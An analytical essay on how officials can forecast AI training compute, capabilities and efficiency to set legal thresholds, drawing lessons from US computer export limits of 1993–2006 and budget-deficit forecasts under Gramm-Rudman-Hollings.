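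Test scores are becoming a worse guide to compute. Epoch AI did not use them to estimate training compute for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer, because the link between scores and training compute may differ for those models. Epoch AI also labels the reliability of its compute estimates. A "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by 10, and a "speculative" one by 30, which is larger than the gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

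The loss of data also makes it hard to tell whether training runs are still growing. In September 2026, Epoch AI's online summary of findings put growth in training compute for leading language models at about 5 times a year since 2020. It listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the largest run should have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A developer may have completed a run that large without disclosing it, or Epoch AI may have been slow to update the summary.

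Growth may really have slowed, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training recipes, and that Grok 4, pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Training runs may also stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and says that growth could slow after 2027 if that trend ends. Kumar and Manning's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it includes the first year of that period.

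### Chips and money

Outsiders can still track AI chip supply, because manufacturers and their customers report sales and spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. All three rates are faster than the 2.25 behind Kumar and Manning's lower estimate. If leading developers' share still adds a factor of 1.5, their compute would grow between 3.9 and 5 times a year. The blend of 4.1 is near the bottom of that range.

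Spending forecasts have held up too. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this is in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Large companies plan data centres years ahead and tell investors about them, which makes their spending easier to forecast.

Neither series shows how much of the compute goes into training. Kumar and Manning had to assume that split, but checking it is becoming possible. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has offered estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models.

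### METR's time horizons

Capability thresholds depend on forecasts of what models will be able to do. The most cited trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and records how long a skilled person would need for each one. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, shows how much a forecast depends on where the data begin. The time horizon, or the length of task a model can do, doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Extended for a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. If a model can do a 12-hour task today, then in a year a model could do a task of about one working week at the slowest rate, or about five working weeks at the fastest.

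Later results allow a rough test. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. From that starting point, the three rates predict about 7, 9 and 15 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours. A careful official would have had good reasons to use either the long-run trend or the most recent one, but the first would have given a forecast that was much too low and the second one that was somewhat too high.

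In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, which is minor for a forecaster but could be serious for a law. It would have lowered a model's measured horizon from 12 hours to 9.6, and under a capability threshold of 10 hours, the developer would have lost its legal duties even though the model had not changed.

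By May 2026, METR was warning that its current tasks give unreliable measurements of time horizons above 16 hours, and it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". A forecast that uses the 2024 trend to predict a horizon of several weeks in 2027 cannot be reliably checked unless METR or someone else builds longer tasks.

### Expert panels and prediction sites

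Some capability measures have been steadier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimated, from data to December 2025, that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on that trend. An average over many tests changes more smoothly than any single ability. But laws usually concern a single ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and nobody can infer that ability from a general score.

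The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This should worry regulators, because the experts knew their subject and a ministry convening a panel would probably invite the same people.

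In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates don't help an official decide whether to move a threshold next year, and their accuracy won't be known for two decades.

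Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a stricter version in October 2032. Both dates were later than the site's previous ones, even though test scores were rising faster than the institute's experts had expected. Some of this shift is natural, because each month that passes without the event rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back even if nobody becomes more pessimistic. The site also requires a system to pass a particular list of tests, so progress in other areas may not bring the date closer. Because the forecast changes, an official who cited it in a legal notice would have to give the day they read it.

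### How fast efficiency improves

Officials who want to lower a compute threshold as methods improve need an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, and published figures vary most on this rate. *The Closing Window* cited a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. Epoch AI put existing estimates between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, and left efficiency out of its own model because there was too little evidence about how it affects investment.

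The disagreement affects how soon a legal threshold becomes outdated. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today, a developer could eventually match it with 10^25, at which point the EU's threshold would stop applying. That would take nearly four years if the compute needed falls 1.8-fold a year, about 17 months at 5.3-fold, and less than seven months at sixtyfold. A legislature would have ample time to review its law in the first case but would be too late in the last.

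Gains in training efficiency are hard to measure, partly because a researcher has to choose a test, find models with equal scores and know how much compute each one used, which developers no longer publish. It is also unclear whether improvements made after the main training run should count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be equivalent to as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Results that look like evidence of efficiency often measure something else. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, but parameter count does not measure training compute. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that is the price users pay, not the compute needed for training.

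### What can be forecast a year ahead

The table shows how far apart projections for four quantities are after one year and after three, using the lowest and highest yearly growth rates quoted above. These gaps between published estimates may be smaller than the real errors if all the estimates share a mistake.

| Quantity | Range of yearly growth | Gap after one year | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
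| Total AI computing power | 2.25 to 3.3 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Compute available for AI training | 3.4 to 6.3 times | 1.9 times | 6.4 times |
| METR time horizon (50%) | 3.6 to 17 times | 4.7 times | about 100 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.8 to 60 times | 33 times | about 37,000 times |

An official can reasonably forecast total computing power and the spending behind it a year ahead, because both follow from orders that companies have already placed. The size of the largest training run is probably predictable to within a factor of two or three if developers share their plans. The number of models above a fixed threshold is harder to predict in the first years after the largest runs pass it, because it then depends on how many other companies train models that large. It becomes easier to predict later, but by then the threshold may cover the wrong models.

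Forecasters cannot yet predict efficiency or specific abilities a year ahead precisely enough to set a legal threshold. An official can publish a range for either, but a range that reflects the real uncertainty about efficiency would be wide enough to justify leaving the threshold alone or cutting it by a factor of sixty. Choosing a single number from such a range is a policy decision, and an official might be tempted to choose whichever number is convenient.

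## What happened when the United States forecast computer power to set export limits?

Between 1993 and 2006, American officials had to decide how powerful a computer companies could sell to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. They kept raising the limit, usually because they expected faster machines to be on sale everywhere within months. From 1997 Congress required the President to justify such changes in writing, and its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), checked the justifications. No AI law yet requires as much of the officials who set its thresholds. Despite these checks, the GAO was still reporting the same central fault in 2006 as in 1998.

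### A limit on computing speed

Fast computers help engineers design aircraft, submarines and nuclear weapons, but they also forecast the weather and run banks. The US government wanted to keep the best machines from possible adversaries without costing American companies too many sales. It rated each computer in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export computers above a set rating. MTOPS measured speed, whereas today's AI thresholds count the total operations used in training.

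In 1993 the rules treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By January 2002 the President had revised the limits seven times, and companies needed a licence to sell a computer to China only if it exceeded 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called this a nearly thousandfold increase in eight years. That is growth of about 2.4 times a year, roughly half the yearly factor that Kumar and Manning cite for AI training runs.

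From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four groups by risk. The disputes were mostly about the third group, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, which the auditors called "countries of concern". The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in these countries. Military buyers faced a lower limit until August 2000.

| Announced | Limit for countries of concern | Forecast or evidence used | What the auditors found |
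|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Stanford study's forecast for 1997 | No data behind the forecast |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Eight-processor computers expected in July 2000 | Key terms undefined |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Processors expected within six months | Linked computers left out |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 | 22 of 172 military uses covered |
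| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Linked computers expected to spread | Effect on security not assessed |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Itanium servers expected in early 2002 | One of ten companies made them |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Public list of the 500 fastest computers | Method not documented |

### What section 1211 required

After the 1996 rise, American companies sold several computers to China and Russia without licences, and 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded with section 1211 of the defence act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the section as later amended. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If Commerce or another reviewing agency objected within ten days,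 the exporter needed a licence.

The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send four congressional committees an unclassified report, with a classified supplement if necessary. It had to cover at least these points:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

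A new level could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days. For example, the President reported changes to Congress on 30 August 2000, and the notification level rose from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, 2000). In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait for later changes to 60 days, not counting the days after a final adjournment.

The President could raise the licensing level at once but had to wait six months to raise the notification level. During those six months, a company could sell a 25,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese university without applying for a licence, but it still had to notify the government, which could object. Section 1211 did not require audits of the President's reports. Members of Congress requested the early audits, and a separate law at the end of 2000 required GAO to assess each proposed change.

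### The audits from 1998 to 2001

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the January 1996 increase in the export limit. Officials had relied heavily on a study that Commerce and the Defense Department commissioned from Stanford University. It concluded that computers up to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis behind either conclusion. The study assumed that companies lost track of a model about two years after it went on sale, and its estimates of how many units made tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. It did not assess what foreign militaries could do with the computers because, its main author said, the government did not collect that information. Two and a half years after the limit was raised, the Energy Department finished a study of how China, India and others could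 use the computers in nuclear weapons work.

Commerce, which called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War", disagreed with the auditors about what "available" means. The auditors asked whether a country of concern could buy a comparable computer from a foreign company. Mostly it could not, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had their own export controls. Commerce thought this question was too narrow when American machines were on sale all over the world and markets had become hard to police. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to very different limits, and Congress cannot tell which one the President has taken from a report that says only "widely available".

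GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that no export law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and that the President's July 1999 report did not define them either. The new limits closely followed Intel's plans. Intel estimated that a computer with eight of the processors it planned for mid-2000 would rate 12,251 MTOPS, and the new civilian limit was 12,300. A four-processor version would rate 6,250, and the new military limit was 6,500. Defense told the auditors that such machines would sell in the millions, but an industry study that Defense had used expected sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor computers and fewer than 200,000 with eight. Without a definition, nobody could say whether sales of 200,000 were enough to make a machine uncontrollable. GAO recommended that Commerce define the terms, and Commerce replied that they required judgment.

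The July 1999 report also left out the third point in section 1211, the effect on national security. Congress had asked about adversaries' weapons, but the report instead discussed the importance of a healthy American computer industry. Defense and Commerce argued that this was the most serious security question because the military depended on that industry, and they may have been right.

By the time GAO published *Export Controls* (2000), government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was out of date. A computer's MTOPS rating depended almost entirely on the clock speed of its processors and ignored factors such as how fast it could fetch data from memory. A more serious problem was that anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster. Researchers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.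 GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to look for a better measure. Commerce and Defense replied that such work was already under way, but neither produced documents showing this when the auditors asked for them.

The same audit compared the August 2000 report with a 1998 study of military uses sponsored by Defense and Commerce. The study listed 172 uses that ran on computers up to the new limit, and the President's report mentioned 22. Defense officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review. A few months later, GAO's Senate testimony, *Export Controls* (2001), found that the President had not adequately justified the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, either.

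### The Itanium forecast

The rise in the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS depended on a single forecast. In December 2001 the President reported to Congress that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would rate close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. The report named ten companies that would make them, including IBM, Dell, Hewlett Packard, Hitachi and NEC.

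The forecast came from the companies that wanted a higher limit. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of computer firms and trade associations, had written to Commerce asking for one. Industry representatives told Defense officials that these servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the market that mattered in the long run, and that foreign rivals would capture it unless the limit was raised. Commerce's regulations allowed but did not require a formal study of foreign supply, which would have tested the claim. Commerce staff looked at the manufacturers' websites but did not do the study. Officials told GAO that this was because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said that the department could not afford such studies.

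The auditors contacted all ten companies. As of May 2002, only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because they saw too little software and too few buyers for such a powerful machine. According to a market research firm, no company shipped one in the first quarter of 2002.

Commerce already had figures that should have raised doubts about its forecast. In 2001 it had received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, including six for sales to China, which it approved. Such a small market gave little reason to expect many companies to enter it. Officials correctly judged that a company could build such a machine, since Unisys had built one, but they overestimated how many companies would want to, even though they were looking only a few months ahead. A careful projection of processor speeds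 with an honest error range would not have prevented this mistake.

A Unisys official co-chaired the coalition. GAO mentioned this in a footnote and did not accuse anyone of misleading the government. A firm building such a server may have sincerely expected its rivals to do the same. Officials could still have treated the forecast as a claim from an interested party and called the other nine companies.

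### How Commerce and State replied

The Commerce Department rejected the audit. Secretary Donald Evans wrote that the administration had reviewed the controls thoroughly, with advice from other departments, an industry advisory panel and foreign governments. The department conceded that the forecast market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated". It argued, citing the auditors' finding from 2000, that the limit had to reflect computing power that people could already get by clustering. It said it kept using MTOPS because section 1211 required it to.

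The State Department accepted that the President's report had shortcomings but said they did not affect its main conclusion, that "high performance computers can no longer be controlled effectively". It added that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing software for clusters.

Clustering was a better argument than Itanium, but the President had not made it in his report to Congress, which said only that the government would assess the effect of clustering later. The government was also divided about clustering, because a Defense study of October 2001 had found that clusters did not match single machines and did not justify lifting controls on every class of computer. Clustering also did not explain why the limit was 190,000. There should have been no limit if clustering had made control impossible. If it had only weakened control, the government needed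 to estimate what clusters in China or Russia could do, and the departments gave GAO no analysis that led from such an estimate to 190,000.

The US limit did not change at first. In December 2002 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, raised its own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States adopted the new level a year later, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

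### A new measure in 2006

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor). The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. The change was the auditors' one clear success, because Commerce had convened the panel they recommended in 2000 and the panel had agreed on the new formula.

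The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops had a familiar weakness in that outsiders could not check how it was chosen. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials collected a great deal of data but did not record how they got from it to 0.75. They relied partly on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, compiled from reports by owners and makers. Commerce defended the list as a trusted source that a formal study would have used anyway, which seems fair. Defense said government experts had compared the list with their own tests and found consistent results, but did not say how many machines they had compared. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern, with extensive conditions attached, and 28 of them would no longer have needed a licence under the new limit.

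After nearly nine years under section 1211, the Defense Department also told GAO that a full analysis of military uses was impractical because there were too many of them and computers changed too fast. GAO pointed out that the President's report did not mention this and that the departments had never asked Congress to change the requirement.

### Why the audits changed so little

Section 1211 required the President to send a report but did not assign anyone to judge whether it was good enough. The waiting period began when the report arrived, and the new level took effect when the period ended, even if the report left out one of the three points. Congress could stop a change only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

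Poor timing also weakened the audits, but it only partly explains why they had little effect. The audit of the 1996 rise came 32 months late, and the audit of the Itanium forecast came about five months after the new limit took effect. But the November 1999 audit came out two months before the higher military limit began, and the December 2000 audit came out two months before the notification level rose, yet both changes went ahead on schedule. Between those two audits, Congress cut its own waiting period by two thirds, evidently preferring faster changes to better reports.

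The auditors criticised the reasons for each limit but did not propose a different limit, so a department could accept the criticism and keep the number, as State did in 2002. By then, Defense officials had told the auditors that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the 190,000 figure. If they were right, an analysis of military uses would have taken a lot of work without changing the limit.

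The audits succeeded on the choice of measure, where officials, companies and auditors all agreed that MTOPS was bad and a better measure did not oblige anyone to set a lower limit. The auditors' other main recommendations were that the Defense Department assess the threat from exported computers and work out countermeasures. That work might have produced a reason to stop raising the limit, but GAO reported in 2006 that the department had done neither. In 2002 GAO had also suggested that Congress insist on full compliance before any further change, and the online entry for its *Export Controls* (2002) lists that suggestion as "Closed – Not Implemented".

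### How far the case carries over to AI

Limits on AI training compute can become less effective over time, much as the export limits did. A country could get more computing power than the export limit allowed by clustering machines that were each below it. Distillation and more efficient training can similarly weaken a limit on training compute. Officials may also be slow to fix such a problem even after it is widely acknowledged. MTOPS was replaced more than five years after an audit called it outdated.

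The main argument for raising the export limit does not apply to AI thresholds. An export licence is pointless if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, so a sound forecast of wide availability was a good reason to stop requiring one. A duty to test a model or report an accident is still useful when many developers have to comply. A forecast of 165 models above the EU threshold would help officials estimate their workload, but not judge whether those models are safe. An AI threshold may also need to be lowered, whereas all seven MTOPS revisions, as far as the records show, loosened the controls.

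Mistakes in setting export limits were hard to reverse. The government no longer controlled a computer once it had reached a Chinese laboratory, and in 2002 the Commerce Department still had to do more than 700 checks on exported machines in China. A regulator that sets an AI threshold too high can later lower it and apply the duties to models still on sale, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

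AI forecasts will be harder to check. Companies would advertise, sell and ship Itanium, so an auditor could refute the forecast about it with ten enquiries and sales figures. Leading AI developers keep the size of their training runs private, so an auditor would need legal access to those sizes or to the notifications that developers send the Commission. AI forecasts must also look further ahead. In *High Performance Computers* (2001), part of a yearly report on export controls, Commerce promised to review the limits every six months, so each forecast had to hold only briefly. California's advice on its AI threshold has to last much longer.

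The 2000 audit also listed ways to set a limit without a forecast. Under one, from Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, officials would count only processors that had gone into mass production in the previous 180 days, and a company would have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 units of a computer domestically before exporting it freely. Under another, the limit would track the performance of the computer at a chosen rank on the list of the 500 fastest, much like a frontier-relative threshold for AI. Its supporters said the list was public and would not jump because of one or two new chips. Under Sandia's rule, the Itanium forecast would have done no harm, because no company had shipped a 32-processor Itanium server when the limit went up.

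Critics doubted that the sales figures would be reliable, and one government official objected that sales provide no information about national security. Both objections also apply to a threshold set relative to frontier AI models, because it depends on what developers disclose and rises with the industry regardless of the danger. One advantage of such a threshold is that a company can't raise it by predicting what its competitors will build.

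## Why do official forecasts lean when a duty depends on them?

The companies behind the Itanium forecast wanted a higher export limit, and their forecast erred in their favor. One such error could be chance, but a forecaster whose errors mostly run the same way is leaning. Anyone who produces or supplies an official number has reasons to lean if a legal duty depends on it. Some of those reasons are respectable, so hiring honest officials won't remove the problem.

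### Who gains from a high or a low number

A rule might raise a reporting threshold tenfold once an agency forecasts more than 50 models above it. A government that wanted to attract AI companies would then gain from a forecast of 51, which would free most developers from the duty, while one that wanted closer supervision would gain from a forecast of 49. Neither would have to invent anything, because published growth rates for training compute differ enough to support either number.

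Fear of blame also pushes an agency towards forecasts of fast progress. If a model that it failed to cover helps someone make a weapon, the agency will face an inquiry, whereas needless paperwork for harmless models only annoys a few companies. Budget officials feel a similar pressure. The economist Jeffrey Frankel writes in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) that Canada's government overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. He also speculates in a footnote that Sweden may have exaggerated its deficits to stay out of the euro.

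The agency needs information that companies hold, such as the size of their planned training runs and how fast their methods are improving. A developer that wants a higher threshold has reason to overstate how many large models are coming. If it fears a lower threshold, it has reason to keep quiet about efficiency gains. The agency can compare what companies tell it with what they tell investors about their growth, but a developer can still bias the forecast by not answering.

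### Why an honest official might report the 80th percentile

Ordinary caution can also make a forecast lean. Suppose an official must report a single number, *q*, for an uncertain quantity. Each unit by which *q* is too high causes a loss of *a*, and each unit by which it is too low causes a loss of *b*. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability the official assigns to the outcome falling below *q*.

Now suppose the official raises q by one small unit. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below it, so the overshoot grows and the official loses a. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above it, so the undershoot shrinks and the official saves b. Raising q pays until the expected loss equals the expected saving:

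a × F(q) = b × (1 − F(q)), which gives F(q) = b / (a + b).

The best number to report is therefore the b/(a + b) quantile, the value that the outcome has a b/(a + b) chance of falling below. It equals the median only if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

Suppose a regulator wants to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to keep pace with a year of better training methods. She thinks the compute needed for a given ability will fall about fourfold, with a 10% chance that it falls less than twofold and a 10% chance that it falls more than eightfold. If she forecasts too large a fall, she will lower the threshold too far and cover harmless models, and if she forecasts too small a fall, she will miss dangerous ones. She considers missing a dangerous model four times as bad as covering a harmless one, so a is 1, b is 4 and b/(a + b) is 0.8.

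She therefore reports the 80th percentile. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, that is about a 6.3-fold fall, which puts the new threshold at 1.6 × 10^25. The median would have put it at 2.5 × 10^25. Her choice is sensible because it cuts the expected loss from error by about 30%. But if she publishes 6.3 as her forecast, the outcome should fall below it in four years out of five, and she will seem to exaggerate AI progress.

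A colleague with the same beliefs might think that burdening companies is four times worse than missing a model. He would report the 20th percentile, which lowers the forecast by a factor of about 2.5. The two officials would disagree only about which mistake is worse, but readers would suppose that they disagreed about the speed of AI progress.

Hidden margins can also compound. If a second office mistook 6.3 for a median and added the same margin again, it would arrive at a tenfold fall and a threshold of 10^25. Those figures would be right only if missing a dangerous model were about 20 times worse than covering a harmless one, which nobody had decided.

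The remedy is to publish the forecast and the safety margin separately. The regulator would announce a median forecast of a fourfold increase, then a safety margin that multiplies it by about 1.6, because she considers missing a model four times worse than covering one unnecessarily. Engineers could challenge the forecast, and legislators could challenge the margin. An American appeals court made a similar distinction in 2013, when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not bias a forecast of cellulosic biofuel production to encourage producers.

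The quantile rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error. If a single model just below the threshold could cause a catastrophe, the right margin would depend on how likely the extreme outcomes are, which forecasters know least about. Officials would then have even more reason to publish the margin as a separate judgment. But this doesn't stop anyone from biasing the median forecast, as the American budget of the 1980s showed.

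### A budget law that depended on a forecast

In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which worked much like the forecast-based triggers that people might write for AI. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes the mechanism. The act set a lower target for the federal deficit each year, reaching zero in 1991. If the official forecast exceeded the target by more than a set margin, which was $10 billion in most years, the President had to order automatic spending cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. *The U.S. Fiscal Problem* (Auerbach, 1994) points out that once officials had declared the target met for a year, they ignored later forecasts for that year.

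At first, the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and Congress's Congressional Budget Office (CBO) shared the forecasting. They averaged their differences, and the head of the GAO issued the final figures. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer of the legislature could not compel the President to act. Congress responded in 1987 by giving the decisive forecast to OMB's director, who had to consider CBO's figures and explain any differences. The President also had to propose a budget that met the target, so OMB both wrote the plan and judged whether it worked.

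Winters (2002), in *Proposed and Actual Budget Totals for the Fiscal Years 1980 Through 2001*, lists what each office expected from the President's budget about 20 months before each fiscal year ended. The table sets those forecasts beside the targets and the outcomes. CBO's figure for 1991 comes from Reischauer's testimony of March 1990, because Winters lists CBO's 1990 estimate again for 1991.

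| Fiscal year | Target when the President proposed the budget | White House forecast | CBO forecast for the same budget | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $144.0bn | $143.6bn | $159.7bn | $149.8bn |
| 1988 | $108.0bn | $107.8bn | $134.4bn | $155.2bn |
| 1989 | $136.0bn | $129.5bn | $165bn | $152.5bn |
| 1990 | $100.0bn | $92.5bn | $120bn | $221.2bn |
| 1991 | $64.0bn | $63.1bn | $131bn | $269.4bn |

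The White House forecast met the target every year, three times with less than $1 billion to spare, but the actual deficit exceeded the forecast every year. In the first three years, the White House forecasts were too low by about $26 billion on average, while CBO's were too high twice and too low once, and their errors nearly cancelled out. Both offices' forecasts were more than $100 billion too low in each of the last two years. GAO's *The Budget Deficit* attributes part of the sudden rise in 1990 to the cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

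Comparing the forecasts with outcomes is slightly unfair to the White House, because Congress changed the President's budgets before passing them. The gap between the two offices' forecasts is better evidence, since both were estimating the effects of the same proposals. Under the targets, the gap ranged from $16 billion to $68 billion. It was $11 billion for 1985 and $5 billion for 1986, whose budgets predated the law. After Congress replaced the fixed targets in 1990, the gap fell below $10 billion for the 1992 budget, and for 1993 the White House had the more pessimistic forecast. This pattern fits a lean that the law encouraged, though five budgets are a small sample and the offices had differed by $30 billion over 1983, when there was no target.

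The size of the automatic spending cuts required by law depended on whose deficit forecast was used. In January 1990 Robert Reischauer (1990), then director of CBO, told a House committee that the 1991 deficit would be $138 billion if policies stayed the same, which implied cuts of 19% in defence and 28% elsewhere. OMB's forecast was $101 billion, which implied cuts of 9% and 13%. A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Deficit as High as $141 Billion Projected* had reported a similar gap, with cuts of about $30 billion under CBO's forecast and $17 billion under OMB's.

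Economic assumptions accounted for $26 billion of the $37 billion gap in January 1990. In a regular survey of private forecasters, 36 of 39 expected slower growth in 1991 than the White House did. For later years the White House assumed that productivity would grow at about its average rate since the Second World War, while CBO used the slower rate of the 1970s and 1980s. Reischauer conceded that the White House assumptions were possible. Forecasters of AI time horizons also have to choose the date from which to measure a trend, and an official with a target to meet can always find a defensible date that supports it.

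Omitting costs also skewed official forecasts. In the March testimony, bank-rescue and other deposit insurance costs accounted for $29 billion of CBO's adjustment to the President's 1991 budget. The White House had deliberately excluded the rescue agency's working capital, citing uncertainty about how the act should count it.

By October 1990 OMB's own forecast had risen to $147.3 billion, and the act called for cuts of about a third in the programmes it covered. The President and Congress negotiated a different plan and replaced the law. Senator Ernest Hollings, one of its sponsors, had already complained that politicians were using it "as a shield to hide behind" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The law may still have been useful despite bad forecasts. In *Taxes and Spending Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings*, Reischauer (1990) doubted that any other process would clearly have achieved even its modest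 success.

### Official forecasts in 33 countries

Frankel tested whether the American pattern was general. He collected official forecasts of budget balances and economic growth from 33 countries, 26 of them European, and compared them with the outcomes one, two and three years later. The average errors, shown in the table, were all optimistic.

| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
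|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, as a share of GDP | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Economic growth rate | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Any forecaster would normally make larger errors at longer horizons, but unbiased errors should still average about zero. Frankel's explanation for the bias is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. He also found that when growth fell one percentage point short of a forecast, the budget fell short by about half a point, so a government can make its budget look better by assuming faster growth.

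Governments were more optimistic in booms. For each point that output stood above its long-run trend, the two-year budget forecast was too optimistic by a further 0.26 points. Among euro members, whose rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP, Frankel found a figure of 0.51 points. His regression has no separate boom term for countries outside the rule, so 0.51 is best compared with the 0.26 average, which includes the euro members. That comparison suggests that the rule made this optimism worse, but it doesn't measure the difference exactly.

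Two other findings support that reading. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later study, found that most euro countries with deficits above 3% kept forecasting, every year until the 2010 crisis, that they would soon fall below it. Frankel found that in the five years before countries joined the euro, their budget forecasts were not overly optimistic, although their growth forecasts were too high. Admission depended on the deficit a country reported, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped it join.

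Forecasts by South Africa, Canada, New Zealand and Chile were too cautious on average. The American and British three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP even though neither country had a euro rule to satisfy, so a legal target can't be the only cause. Frankel adds that some officials may knowingly publish an ambitious plan to encourage restraint, expecting spending to exceed it before the year ends. Calling such a target a forecast misleads people, even if unintentionally.

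### Telling a lean from an honest mistake

A forecaster with nothing at stake can also err in one direction for years if growth changes pace. In every year from 1993 to 2000, the actual American budget balance was better than either the White House or CBO had forecast for the President's proposals. If errors in either direction were equally likely and independent, eight in a row on the same side would happen about once in 128 tries, so both offices would fail a simple test for bias. But they answered to different branches of government, and both probably erred because they didn't foresee how fast tax receipts would grow. The President's budget for 2000 forecast receipts of $1,883 billion, and the government collected $2,025 billion.

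CBO, which had no target to meet, had earlier erred the other way. Auerbach found that its deficit forecasts for each year from 1988 to 1993 were too low, even after he allowed for policy changes. A simple time trend could have predicted about a third of the variation in one type of revenue error, so CBO was slow to learn from its mistakes, which is a fault in its method and not evidence of a motive.

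The same problem weakens Frankel's averages. His three-year forecasts for many European countries cover only 2001 to 2009, ending in the financial crisis, which hit all of them together. Part of the 1.5-point error is probably that one shock repeated across many countries' figures. The problem affects the findings about euro members less, because they concern how errors varied with the rule.

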